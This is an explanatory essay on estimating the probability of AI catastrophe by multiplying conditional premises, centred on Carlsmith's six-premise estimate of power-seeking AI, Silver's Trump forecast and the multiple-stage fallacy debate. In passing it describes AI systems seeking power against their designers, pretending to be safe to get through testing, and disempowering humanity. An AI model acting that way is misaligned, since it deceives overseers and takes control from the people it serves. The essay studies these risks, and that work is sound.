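# Multiplying premises to estimate AI catastrophe: independence, correlation and the multiple-stage fallacy

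## The six-premise estimate and the objection to it

Some researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence by splitting the outcome into several claims, called premises, giving each a probability, and multiplying. The product is the probability that all the premises are true. In a much-discussed 2021 estimate, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of six premises and arrived at about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Critics think such estimates tend to be too low, and they call the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Defenders reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, and that breaking a hard question into parts is often the best anyone can do.

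A little probability theory settles part of this dispute at once.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

An unconditional probability is the probability of a claim without assuming any others. A conditional probability is the probability of a claim assuming that certain other claims are true. The probability of B given A is usually written P(B | A).

Suppose a commuter takes a bus and then a train, and records delays over 100 winter mornings. The bus was late on 20 mornings, the train on 15, and both on 12. Let A be the premise that the bus will be late on a similar morning, and B the premise that the train will be late that morning. Based on the record, the unconditional probabilities are 20% for A and 15% for B. But the train was late on 12 of the 20 mornings when the bus was late, so P(B | A) is 60%. The two premises are positively correlated because heavy snow delays both buses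 and trains. The snow is a common cause, meaning a single fact that makes several premises more likely together.

How likely is it that both are late? The record gives the answer directly, 12%. The chain rule gives the same answer by multiplication:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 20% × 60% = 12%.

The chain rule follows from multiplying both sides of the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), by P(A). The premises can be taken in any order. Of the 15 mornings with a late train, 12 (80%) also had a late bus, so starting with the train gives 15% × 80% = 12% again. A commuter who multiplied the two unconditional probabilities would get 20% × 15% = 3%, a quarter of the right figure.

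Two premises are independent when learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The product of their unconditional probabilities equals the probability that both are true if and only if the premises are independent. The claim that multiplying probabilities "assumes independence" is therefore true only of unconditional probabilities. The chain rule holds however strongly the premises depend on one another, because its conditional probabilities already account for that dependence.

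The rule extends to any number of premises. Each new factor is the probability of the next premise given all the ones before it:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

PSTAT 120A's *Conditional Probability, and Independence* (2022), a set of university course slides, illustrates this by calculating the probability of drawing two red balls and then two white ones, without replacement, from an urn of 8 red and 4 white balls. Each draw changes what remains in the urn, so the draws are dependent, but the chain rule still gives the correct probability, 8/12 × 7/11 × 4/10 × 3/9, or about 5.7%. Treating the draws as independent would give 8/12 × 8/12 × 4/12 × 4/12, or about 4.9%, which is too low. Assuming independence can also give a figure that is too high. For two red balls in a row it gives 44% instead of the true 42%, because drawing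 one red ball makes a second slightly less likely.

If each factor is conditional on all the premises before it, and the numbers are accurate, then their product is the probability that all the premises are true, however many there are. A critic can therefore dispute whether the numbers are the right conditional probabilities, and whether the catastrophe requires every premise, but not the multiplication itself.

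### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of this argument concerns an estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote in April 2021 and released as a preprint in June 2022. He estimates the probability that people build AI systems, lose control of them, and permanently lose power to them, which is a narrower subject than AI risk in general.

Carlsmith has in mind what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model can represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people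 and the environment. By these definitions, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that only writes out a business plan on request does not count as planning, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold for capability low, below "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he warned that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

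The premises concern power-seeking that the designers did not intend and that arises from faults in a system's objectives. In a March 2022 talk on the report, Carlsmith illustrated the idea with the example of an employee who cleverly steals the firm's money. Such an employee is competent enough but is trying to do the wrong thing, whereas one who gives a bad presentation has failed in competence.

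The table below states the six premises in plain words and gives his probability for each. Each premise refers to the period up to 2070. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Premise | Probability, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
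| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
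| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically reach.

The numbers are judgments, supported only by the reasons he gives for them. The first, 65%, is his own forecast of AI progress. He drew on Open Philanthropy's research, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that put more than 65% on "transformative AI" by 2070, and he thought it would be strangely confident to go below 10%. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and a broad understanding of the world seem useful for much of what people want AI to do. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems do the work without adding up to an APS system.

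The third premise is the hardest to state because it compares two difficulties: making an APS system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and making a faulty one that somebody would still want to use. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power wrongly in any circumstances, but he was much less sure about the premise's lower standard. He expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before release, and he regarded a system that successfully pretends to be safe as a fairly specific case that needs a particular pattern of incentives. He assigned the premise a probability of 40%.

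The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave it 65%, counting against it the warnings that smaller accidents would give, the limited abilities of some faulty systems, and everybody's strong interest in avoiding mistakes of that size. The fifth premise requires much more, since damage on that scale would leave humanity in charge of the world. But he thought a world that had let things get that far would already be in a dire position, and he gave the premise 40%. He spent little time on the sixth.

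### What Carlsmith says about conditioning and bias

Carlsmith marks the conditioning in the premises themselves. After the fourth he writes "| (1)–(3)", meaning that its 65% is a probability given that the first three premises are true, and after the sixth he writes "| (1)–(5)". The calculation therefore uses the chain rule, which does not require the premises to be independent. In at least some places, his commentary also explains how the conditioning affects his estimates. He writes that the probability of high-impact failures after deployment "goes up a lot" once he conditions on the second and third premises, because people are then probably building systems that would misbehave and are tempted to deploy them anyway. Carlsmith knew that marking a probability as conditional does not guarantee that its author has adjusted it enough.

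He names three ways a many-premise argument can mislead. People may find it hard to imagine properly what they would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The answer may also depend on the number of premises, because if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra one lowers the product. And the conclusion may be true even though some of the premises are false.

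He fully accepts the last of these. His 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because it excludes routes by which one could happen even if a listed premise is false. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Somebody might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for routes like these, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. He does not count catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

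Carlsmith partly addresses the worry about the number of premises in an appendix, where he restates the argument with three: APS systems become feasible (65%), the dangerous kind is much easier to build than the safe kind while still attractive to deploy (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, again about 5%. He also restates the premises as claims that things will go well, and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He does not think these exercises do much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also warns that an estimator who uses very few premises, or guesses at the conclusion directly, can overlook how conjunctive an outcome is, meaning how many things must all happen for it to occur.

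He did not claim precision for the figure. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises gave him answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen since he made the report public, to above 10%. The note doesn't give new numbers for the separate premises, so it doesn't show where he had changed his mind. Moderate increases in just two premises can move the product that far. For example, raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55%, with the rest left alone, brings it to 10.6%.

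### Silver's six stages

The objection to this way of estimating predates Carlsmith's report and arose from an American election. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who created the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article arguing that Donald Trump, then leading in the polls, still had to survive six "stages of doom" to become the Republican presidential candidate. The reference site Arbital lists them in its entry *Multiple stage fallacy* as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. During heightened scrutiny, voters would start to look hard at the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, and in the endgame, party leaders might do everything they could to stop Trump. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* sets out the calculation: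 0.5 to the sixth power is 0.0156, and Silver's forecast was 2%.

Trump then won the nomination. That alone does not show that Silver's estimate was wrong, because things with a 2% probability do happen. Prediction market prices from the middle of the race are stronger evidence. By mid-March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages and had two to go. On Silver's numbers, Trump's chance of getting through both was at most 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday’s primaries*, combined prices from several of these markets and put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74% on the morning of 15 March and 80% that night.

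Later accounts, including Arbital's, often give the comparison as 25% against 75% "in late March". The 75% figure depends on the day and the market. On PredictIt alone, Athavaley (2016), in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*, reported a fall from 67% to 44% in the week up to 1 April. Even 44% is well above 25%, so the point still holds.

But traders in March knew more than that Trump had passed four stages. They also knew his winning margins and which rivals remained, while Silver in August had to average over all the ways Trump might have got that far. Even a good forecaster would sometimes see a gap like the one between Silver's implied 25% for the last two stages and the later price. A gap of fifty points does suggest that he misjudged what a Trump who survived until March would look like, but it is weaker evidence against the original 2%. If Silver had kept 50% for each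 of the first four stages and put 74% on the last two together, his forecast would have been 4.6%, which is about three times what his stages implied but still low.

In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (2016), the complex-systems researchers Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam argued that Silver went wrong by treating the six stages as independent, like coin tosses. Whatever helps a candidate through one stage tends to help with the next, and winning brings momentum. They wrote that the strength of this dependence was unknown and could dominate the result. They also tested the estimate for consistency. Each of the other candidates faced hurdles much like Trump's, so the same reasoning would give each of them about 2% as well. Seventeen candidates at 2% make 34%, yet the party was practically certain to nominate one of them. An equal share would have been about 6% each, and Trump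 was ahead.

Multiplying six probabilities of 50% doesn't by itself show that Silver assumed the stages were independent. The calculation is a valid use of the chain rule if each 50% is conditional on the earlier stages. The objection would then be that 50% was a bad conditional probability for the later stages, which is a criticism of his judgment. According to Scientific American, Silver explained that he had made the early estimates without a statistical model, attaching numbers to a pundit's hunches.

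### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew a general lesson from the episode in a Facebook post of March 2016. He thought that people could make almost any outcome look improbable by listing stages on the way to it, giving each a probability and multiplying. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy, having previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts, and people who have learned to avoid it may come to think that they should always break an event into parts and multiply.

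Among his examples was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, that is, that people frozen at death will one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quoted the charges in full and answered them, maintaining that he had used conditional probabilities and that the method is a good one in general. The charges are these:

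- People multiply unconditional probabilities when they should suppose, at each stage, a world in which every earlier stage has already gone through.
- Even those who know this do not update far enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their beliefs less than seeing it would.
- They neglect alternatives, so that stages which the outcome could bypass are counted as necessary.
- They favour middling probabilities, and a long enough list of middling probabilities drives any product towards zero.
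- A sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to add stages.

Yudkowsky thought the tendency to choose middling probabilities was especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The market price implied a 74% chance that Trump would pass his last two stages, or roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky observed that, without a market to cite, anyone who gave those numbers would have sounded rash. A forecaster anxious to avoid that will shade them towards 50%, and lowering both to just 70% reduces the combined probability to 49%.

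A reader who commented on a repost of the text found the name ambiguous: the fallacy could be breaking an event into stages at all, or making these particular mistakes while doing so. The list of charges supports the narrower reading, on which a careful estimator can answer them one at a time. Yudkowsky went further, writing that he had never used this style of reasoning and recommending that nobody else use it. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". This broader claim is that people are so bad at estimating the conditional probabilities that they would do better not to try. It is consistent with the chain rule, but one failed forecast by one statistician is weak evidence for it. Kaufman asked for more examples, successes as well as failures, before anyone drew a conclusion about the method.

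Carlsmith had read this exchange, and a footnote in his report cites both Yudkowsky and Kaufman beside the list of biases. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded), still argued that the six-premise estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy.

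## Choosing premises the outcome requires

Anyone making such an estimate must first decide which claims to include. The chain rule doesn't help with this choice, because it holds for any set of claims. Soares objects to Carlsmith's six premises partly because he thinks a catastrophe could happen in ways they leave out.

### Lower bounds and excluded routes

The product is the probability that all the premises are true. It equals the probability of the catastrophe if the premises together guarantee the catastrophe and each is necessary for it. Carlsmith's premises guarantee the catastrophe because the last two describe the catastrophe itself. When a list's premises guarantee the catastrophe but are not all necessary, the product is a lower bound on the catastrophe's probability.

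Suppose the premises on some list multiply to 5%, and there is also a 3% chance of a catastrophe in which at least one premise is false. These are separate cases, so their probabilities add:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(catastrophe, with at least one premise false) = 5% + 3% = 8%.

The second term must cover only the excluded routes, which are the ways the catastrophe could happen when at least one listed premise is false. An estimator who estimates a 3% chance of a catastrophe that begins with an accidental release can't just add 3 percentage points, because some of those catastrophes would happen in worlds where all the premises are true, and the chain already counts those.

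Nobody can list every excluded route, but an estimator can account for them all by imagining that a catastrophe has happened and asking how likely it is that every premise was true. Dividing the product of the premises' probabilities by that answer gives the total risk. In the example, the chain contributes 5 of the 8 percentage points, so the answer is 62.5%, and 5% / 0.625 = 8%. With the same 5% product, an answer of 90% gives a total of only 5.6%, while 50% gives 10% and 20% gives 25%.

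Loose premises keep that share high, which is partly why Carlsmith set his capability threshold low. He preferred a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he had yet to hear of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger. He could have required machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, his favourite among the more precise thresholds, but his premises would then have also excluded a takeover by less capable systems. The low threshold makes the later premises less likely, because some APS systems will be too weak to do much harm.

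### Routes around Carlsmith's premises

Soares set out his objections in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies. He put some extra probability on catastrophes that don't quite satisfy the premises. Carlsmith asked which ones, and suggested accidental deployment and scientific curiosity, two of the examples in his own report. Soares mostly had accidental deployment in mind, along with a general category of strange and surprising violations of one clause or another of the premises. He didn't give a probability for either.

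Carlsmith answered by going through his premises. He argued that the last three exclude very little, because almost any story of AI taking over involves a trillion dollars of damage, human disempowerment and a catastrophe as the result. He thought the first premise was fairly minimal too. The remaining premises exclude stories in which the incentives are weak, or in which alignment (making systems that pursue what their designers intend) turns out to be easy but people get it wrong anyway. He didn't think these stories accounted for anywhere near half of the total probability.

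The table below uses his own figures to sort the 95% of cases in which some premise fails according to which premise fails first. The excluded routes would have to be among these cases.

| First premise to fail | Probability | How a catastrophe could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 35% | Systems that don't meet the APS definition seek power |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 13% | Somebody builds them anyway |
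| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 31% | Developers botch an easy problem, or release an unattractive system by accident |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 16% | Hardly any way, since a takeover would normally make all three true |

Each row adds its probability multiplied by the chance of catastrophe within it. If that chance were 5% in the third row, the estimate would rise by 1.6 points. The chance would have to be about 16% for the third row alone to add as much as the whole chain. Carlsmith's later premises imply a chance of catastrophe of about 25% when the third premise is true. Worlds where safety is comparatively easy would therefore have to be about two-thirds as dangerous as worlds where it is hard, which seems implausible.

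Doubling Carlsmith's estimate is less difficult if the routes are spread over the first three rows, which together make up 79% of cases. An average chance of 6.5% across those rows would be enough. The one or two percentage points he actually adds imply an average of between 1% and 3%, which fits his remark that he would be "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that a premise was false. But he is reporting a feeling, and someone who felt the chance was 6% rather than 2% would have no obvious way to show him wrong.

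Even doubled, his estimate would be far below that of Soares, who multiplied his own probabilities for the three-premise version of the argument and got 77%. Almost all of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from the two men's different views of the premises. The objection that multiplication leaves out routes to catastrophe is logically correct, but it matters less for this list than the word "fallacy" suggests.

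An estimator who worries about a particular route to catastrophe can also delete the premise that excludes it. Carlsmith's three-premise version omits the premise about incentives, so it would count a catastrophe caused by systems that people built out of curiosity. This deletion changes the probability of the alignment premise. Carlsmith gives that premise 40% in his longer list, where it is conditional on strong incentives, and 35% in the shorter one, because he expects dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy less often if the incentives to build them are weak. Together with his 80% for strong incentives, these figures imply a probability of 15% for the alignment premise in worlds without strong incentives.

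The shorter list of premises requires less to be true than the longer one, so it can't be less probable. But Carlsmith's figures give 4.6% for the shorter list and 5.1% for the longer one. The difference could come from rounding, since raising the shorter list's last probability from 20% to 23% would remove it.

### Reaching a safe state

One reviewer of Carlsmith's report raised a different objection, which applies even if the premises cover every route to catastrophe. The reviewer wanted forecasters to estimate the chance of reaching a lasting state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity, much as players of strategy board games often think in terms of positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. Carlsmith's premises instead describe the steps to a disaster, so readers tend to think about whether some particular system will go wrong.

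The reviewer accepted that this makes no difference to the probability theory, since the probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it must still add up to 100%. But the reviewer worried that people who follow the steps to disaster will forget how many developers there may be. Suppose that 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of releasing a system that takes over. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, but someone who pictures one typical developer will think of 3%. The reviewer also expected people to avoid assigning the premises very high probabilities, even though these may be right if safety depends on restraining every developer.

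The calculation with 20 developers probably overstates the effect. Developers copy one another's methods, obey some of the same laws and learn from the same accidents, so their failures are correlated, and the chance that at least one fails is lower than it would be if they were independent. Carlsmith also worded his premises to cover everyone. The fourth is about whether "some" deployed systems seek power, and his comments on it mention the many actors involved and how much they differ in caution. A reader who takes the wording seriously will have included them all. The objection is therefore a claim about how people read such lists, and it would take an experiment to show whether they give lower numbers.

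Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good state is too broad a subject, because it also depends on whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended, whether the future is mediocre without any obvious disaster, and whether other catastrophes come first. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which no one will deploy misaligned systems, and that the report could have stressed this more. The reviewer granted that risks unrelated to AI lay outside the project, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone using Carlsmith's list can consider this without rewriting the list by asking, at the fourth and fifth premises, what would hold back the least careful developer.

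### Where to divide an argument

Carlsmith also gave Soares a more general answer. He thinks arguments have a kind of "true conjunctiveness", which people should try to capture when they write out the premises. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. This requires three unlikely events, so a forecaster should separate them and multiply their probabilities. An overly specific forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years may be conjunctive in the same way, although less obviously. He therefore rejects both the rule that one should never split an argument into many stages and the rule that one should always look for alternatives. He thinks it takes "discriminating taste" to split an argument at its natural divisions, so that the premises show all of its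 conjunctiveness and no more.

A good list of premises should also make correlations easy to see. If several premises share a cause, Carlsmith recommends in his reply to Soares that the cause itself become a premise. In Silver's forecast, the shared cause may have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. The forecaster should then ask how likely that is. Carlsmith adds that the forecaster must also cover the worlds in which Trump wins without being a very effective campaigner.

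That addition turns the chain into a tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that Trump is a very effective campaigner, and that his chance of the nomination is 50% if he is and 1% if he isn't. His overall chance is 20% × 50% + 80% × 1%, which is 10.8%. Leaving out the second branch would make the estimate 0.8 percentage points too low.

With AI, the second branch matters much more. Carlsmith's candidates for underlying factors include a fast or concentrated rise in AI capabilities, the general incompetence of our civilization, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". He thought there would still be a significant risk if such things were false, so the catastrophe doesn't require any of them, and adding one to a chain as an ordinary premise excludes a large route to catastrophe. The two pieces of advice are therefore in tension. A list of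 strictly required premises gives a tight lower bound but may hide why the premises are correlated. An estimator who lists underlying factors instead can see why, but then has to add up the branches.

Arguments with fully independent premises are also harder to find than they seem. Carlsmith points out that if you won the lottery just before New Year, as predicted, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has some strange foresight, and take their other predictions, about lightning and a shark, more seriously. A more ordinary example is a chief executive's detailed plan for a company. Plans that specific usually fail, but the chief executive is in a position to carry this one out.

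Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive. But he thought Carlsmith was wrong to treat catastrophe as the conjunctive outcome, and that humanity's survival is what requires many things to go right.

Probability theory can't settle which premises belong on the list either. Suppose one person includes strong incentives as a premise and another doesn't. If both have accurate numbers and add the routes to catastrophe that their lists exclude, they will arrive at the same total. A forecaster can divide any event into as many parts as she likes without changing its probability. "True conjunctiveness" can therefore describe, at most, which questions people are able to answer well, rather than a property of the probability itself. Carlsmith defends his own list in this way, saying that its "chunks" feel roughly right to him and that reasonable people can be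 uncertain about each of them more or less separately.

The two people can still make progress by each saying how likely the catastrophe would be if the disputed premise were false. If both say practically zero, the catastrophe requires the premise and they can keep it. If one says 1% and the other 10%, they disagree about the world, in this case about what people would build without strong incentives and what would happen as a result. Each of them can also fill in both lists and compare the totals, as Carlsmith did with his three-premise version. Somebody who gets 5% from one list and 15% from the other has made a mistake in at least one of them, but the comparison doesn't show which. To find out whose way of dividing arguments works better in general, they would need forecasts made both ways on many questions with known answers, and AI catastrophe can't supply those questions.

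### The exact wording of a premise

Two people can assign probabilities to the same list of premises and still be estimating different things. Soares said he would replace Carlsmith's concept of an APS system with his own, roughly an AI that can carry out chains of thought long and deep enough to reach really dangerous technology. He expected this to be mostly harmless, but allowed that it might explain some of their apparent disagreement. His 85% for the first premise and Carlsmith's 65% are therefore not quite probabilities of the same claim. Carlsmith noticed the general problem, and thought the overall probability of human disempowerment was less ambiguous than the separate premises. This gives people who disagree a reason to compare their totals before their premises.

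Vague wording can also make it unclear whether the chain includes a scenario. Soares describes a team that knows its system is unsafe but deploys it anyway, because a foreign government has a copy of the code and is about to use it more recklessly. Carlsmith's comments suggest that such a system can meet the third premise's condition of being "superficially attractive to deploy", because he counts competitive pressure among the reasons people might knowingly deploy a dangerous system. A stricter reader would say that it doesn't, give the third premise a lower probability, and treat the case as an excluded route. Either reading works if the estimator counts the scenario exactly once. More precise definitions would prevent the confusion, but Carlsmith warned that too much precision can artificially narrow the range of scenarios, which would exclude more routes.

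The second premise led to an argument of this kind in the comments under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), a post on the website LessWrong by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Yudkowsky attacked Carlsmith's 5% as a multiple-stage fallacy that gave "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, replied that this was false. The 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems, not of anyone trying to build them, and APS systems have to meet a much stricter definition than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

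The report supports Greenblatt. Carlsmith gives 80% to the premise "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems". (The version in his introduction says "build and deploy".) Greenblatt cited the definition of APS systems as footnote 179, but in the preprint it is footnote 178. Footnote 179 explains the word "incentives" in a way that makes the premise broader than it sounds. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make, or the most efficient ones, are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if the buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Likewise, if AI systems that plan and understand power are the most efficient way to get work done, that is enough to create incentives to build them, even if nobody wants an AI with those abilities. And even if the premise is false, which Carlsmith gives a 20% chance, somebody might still try to build an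 APS system.

The commenters still disagreed after the correction because they had different ideas of what "strong" meant. Greenblatt said he would give the premise about 90%. Another commenter offered to bet against him, with spending of more than $1 billion a year as the test, and struggled to think of a definition that the world didn't already meet. Greenblatt had a much larger sum in mind, and he meant incentives at the time when APS systems become feasible, when some other kind of AI might be doing the work better. On reflection, he thought 95% might be closer. One participant spent two minutes looking for a definition of "strong incentives" in the report and didn't find much.

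If Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, changing the probability of the second premise has very little effect on the product. Raising it to 90% increases the product from 5.1% to 5.8%, and raising it to 100% gives 6.4%. Greenblatt thought that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, partly because he believed that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. If he is right, and a catastrophe is just as likely without the incentives as with them, the premise can be removed from the calculation, and the product is again 6.4%.

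## Estimating each premise as if the earlier ones were true

An estimator must give each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true. One way to do this is to picture 100 possible futures and, for each premise in turn, strike out those in which it fails. On Carlsmith's numbers, about 52 futures remain after the first two premises, 21 after the third and 14 after the fourth. The fifth premise is that AI systems' power-seeking grows until it has disempowered nearly all of humanity. Its probability is the share of the 14 remaining futures, rather than of all 100, in which this happens.

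The 14 futures are an unusual sample. In all of them, people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to, dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones, and systems already in use have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Before estimating the fifth premise, the estimator should ask what else is probably true of such a world. Carlsmith doubted the fourth premise partly because he expected a good number of smaller accidents to come before any damage on that scale, and thought people might respond to them well. In the 14 futures, either those accidents never came or the response wasn't good enough. Someone who counts on warnings again at the fifth premise is relying on a safeguard that has already failed once, although a trillion-dollar disaster is also a much bigger warning than anything before it.

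Carlsmith and Soares pictured these futures very differently. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. If so, the fifth premise is true in most futures where the fourth is. He didn't expect a warning to help much either. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that governments still wouldn't put a worldwide stop to gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous.

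Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted how strongly people had reacted to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, research bans and threats to bomb computing clusters could follow. Soares granted that this disaster might have that effect, but thought the scenario was too specific to be likely. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that. Although he had already made each premise conditional on the earlier ones, he said he had been thinking about revising the fifth to reflect a stronger correlation with the fourth.

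### Two ways to get the number wrong

The cruder mistake is to use each premise's unconditional probability. On Carlsmith's numbers, and ignoring excluded routes, that is about 14% for the fourth premise and about 5.4% for the fifth, which can hardly be true unless the four before it are. Multiplying these gives 0.7% for the two together instead of the correct 5.4%, because it counts the rarity of a trillion-dollar failure twice.

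The other mistake is to write "given (1) to (4)" beside the premise, think only briefly about those earlier premises, and adjust the estimate less than they warrant. Nobody can detect this from the number alone. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is already more than seven times its unconditional probability, but the right figure might still be 70%, as Soares's view would suggest, or 20%.

The written reasons are better evidence of whether an author has assumed the earlier premises. If the case for a later premise would read the same without the earlier ones, the author probably hasn't assumed them. Carlsmith does well on this test, since his reasons for the fourth and fifth premises both draw on the ones before. It is harder to check how far those reasons should raise the probabilities, and small underestimates compound. If three later probabilities are each two-thirds of what they should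 be, the product is about 30% of the correct one.

### Imagined surprises and observed ones

Yudkowsky thinks that people reliably make the second mistake. Silver knew what a conditional probability was, so in the Arbital version of his text Yudkowsky guesses that Silver simulated the later stages of the campaign with the beliefs he already held, when he should have used the beliefs he would hold after watching Trump win for months. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests "some sort of reverse hindsight bias". Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that it was predictable. In the reverse case, people who imagine a surprise fail to see how much it would discredit their present view of the world.

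He offers no experiment to support this, but Carlsmith has described a similar experience. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) he recalls that for years he accepted the argument for AI risk intellectually but still expected normality at a gut level. Looking at farmland from a bus window, he would wonder whether he was supposed to imagine it covered in computers. He also noticed that many people became much more worried each time a company released a better AI system, although they could have predicted that better systems were coming. He compares them to young men going to war who would have agreed beforehand that they would probably see friends die, but who hadn't really taken it in. He advises working out now what one will learn later and worrying accordingly.

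This makes the charge plausible, but when a person's belief changes more after seeing an event than after imagining it, the larger change may be the mistaken one, because people can overreact to vivid events. Carlsmith used to treat his lack of gut-level alarm as a sign that the argument might be mistaken. He now gives that feeling less weight on AI, but still thinks gut feelings can carry information. An observed event also brings details that no one could have supposed in advance, so some difference between the two changes is reasonable.

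### What early success says about later premises

Soares has a more general reason for thinking the later probabilities should be high. He argues that the future usually surprises people, so if one clear prediction comes true and then another, whatever process produced the whole series "was probably onto something". An estimator who supposes that the first few premises are true should therefore be much more confident in the rest.

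Soares's argument requires each number to be higher than it would be if the earlier premises hadn't come true. The numbers can still fall from one premise to the next. Carlsmith's number for his third premise could be lower than the one for his second simply because the third premise is a more doubtful claim.

Carlsmith agreed with the point but was unsure what could connect his own premises. How hard it is to align an AI system seemed to him "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense," with how soon such systems arrive or how well civilization responds. He saw no shared cause, like snow that delays both a bus and a train. The best connection he could find was that if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about one of these things, we should think him more likely to be right about the others. For someone assigning probabilities, this kind of connection matters as much as a shared cause.

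People usually estimate AI risk because someone else has argued that it is high. If the early premises come true, that is evidence for the other person's whole view of AI, including the parts that bear on the later premises. But an estimator can't simply start thinking the way that person does. An investor who bets against the market on three unrelated companies, and loses each time, has good reason not to bet against it on a fourth. She can only defer to the market, because she still doesn't know how it arrives at better prices and her own method of valuing companies hasn't improved. An estimator can likewise give more weight to the other person's numbers without understanding why they are right, but this doesn't come naturally, because her own reasons feel as convincing as before.

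How much weight to give Soares's numbers once the early premises come true depends on how differently he and Carlsmith rated those premises. Soares gave quick figures for all six of Carlsmith's premises: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Suppose an estimator starts with invented weights of 80% on Carlsmith's numbers being right and 20% on Soares's. The chance that the first two premises are both true is 85% on Soares's numbers and 52% on Carlsmith's. If both come true, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, raises the weight on Soares's numbers from 20% to 29%.

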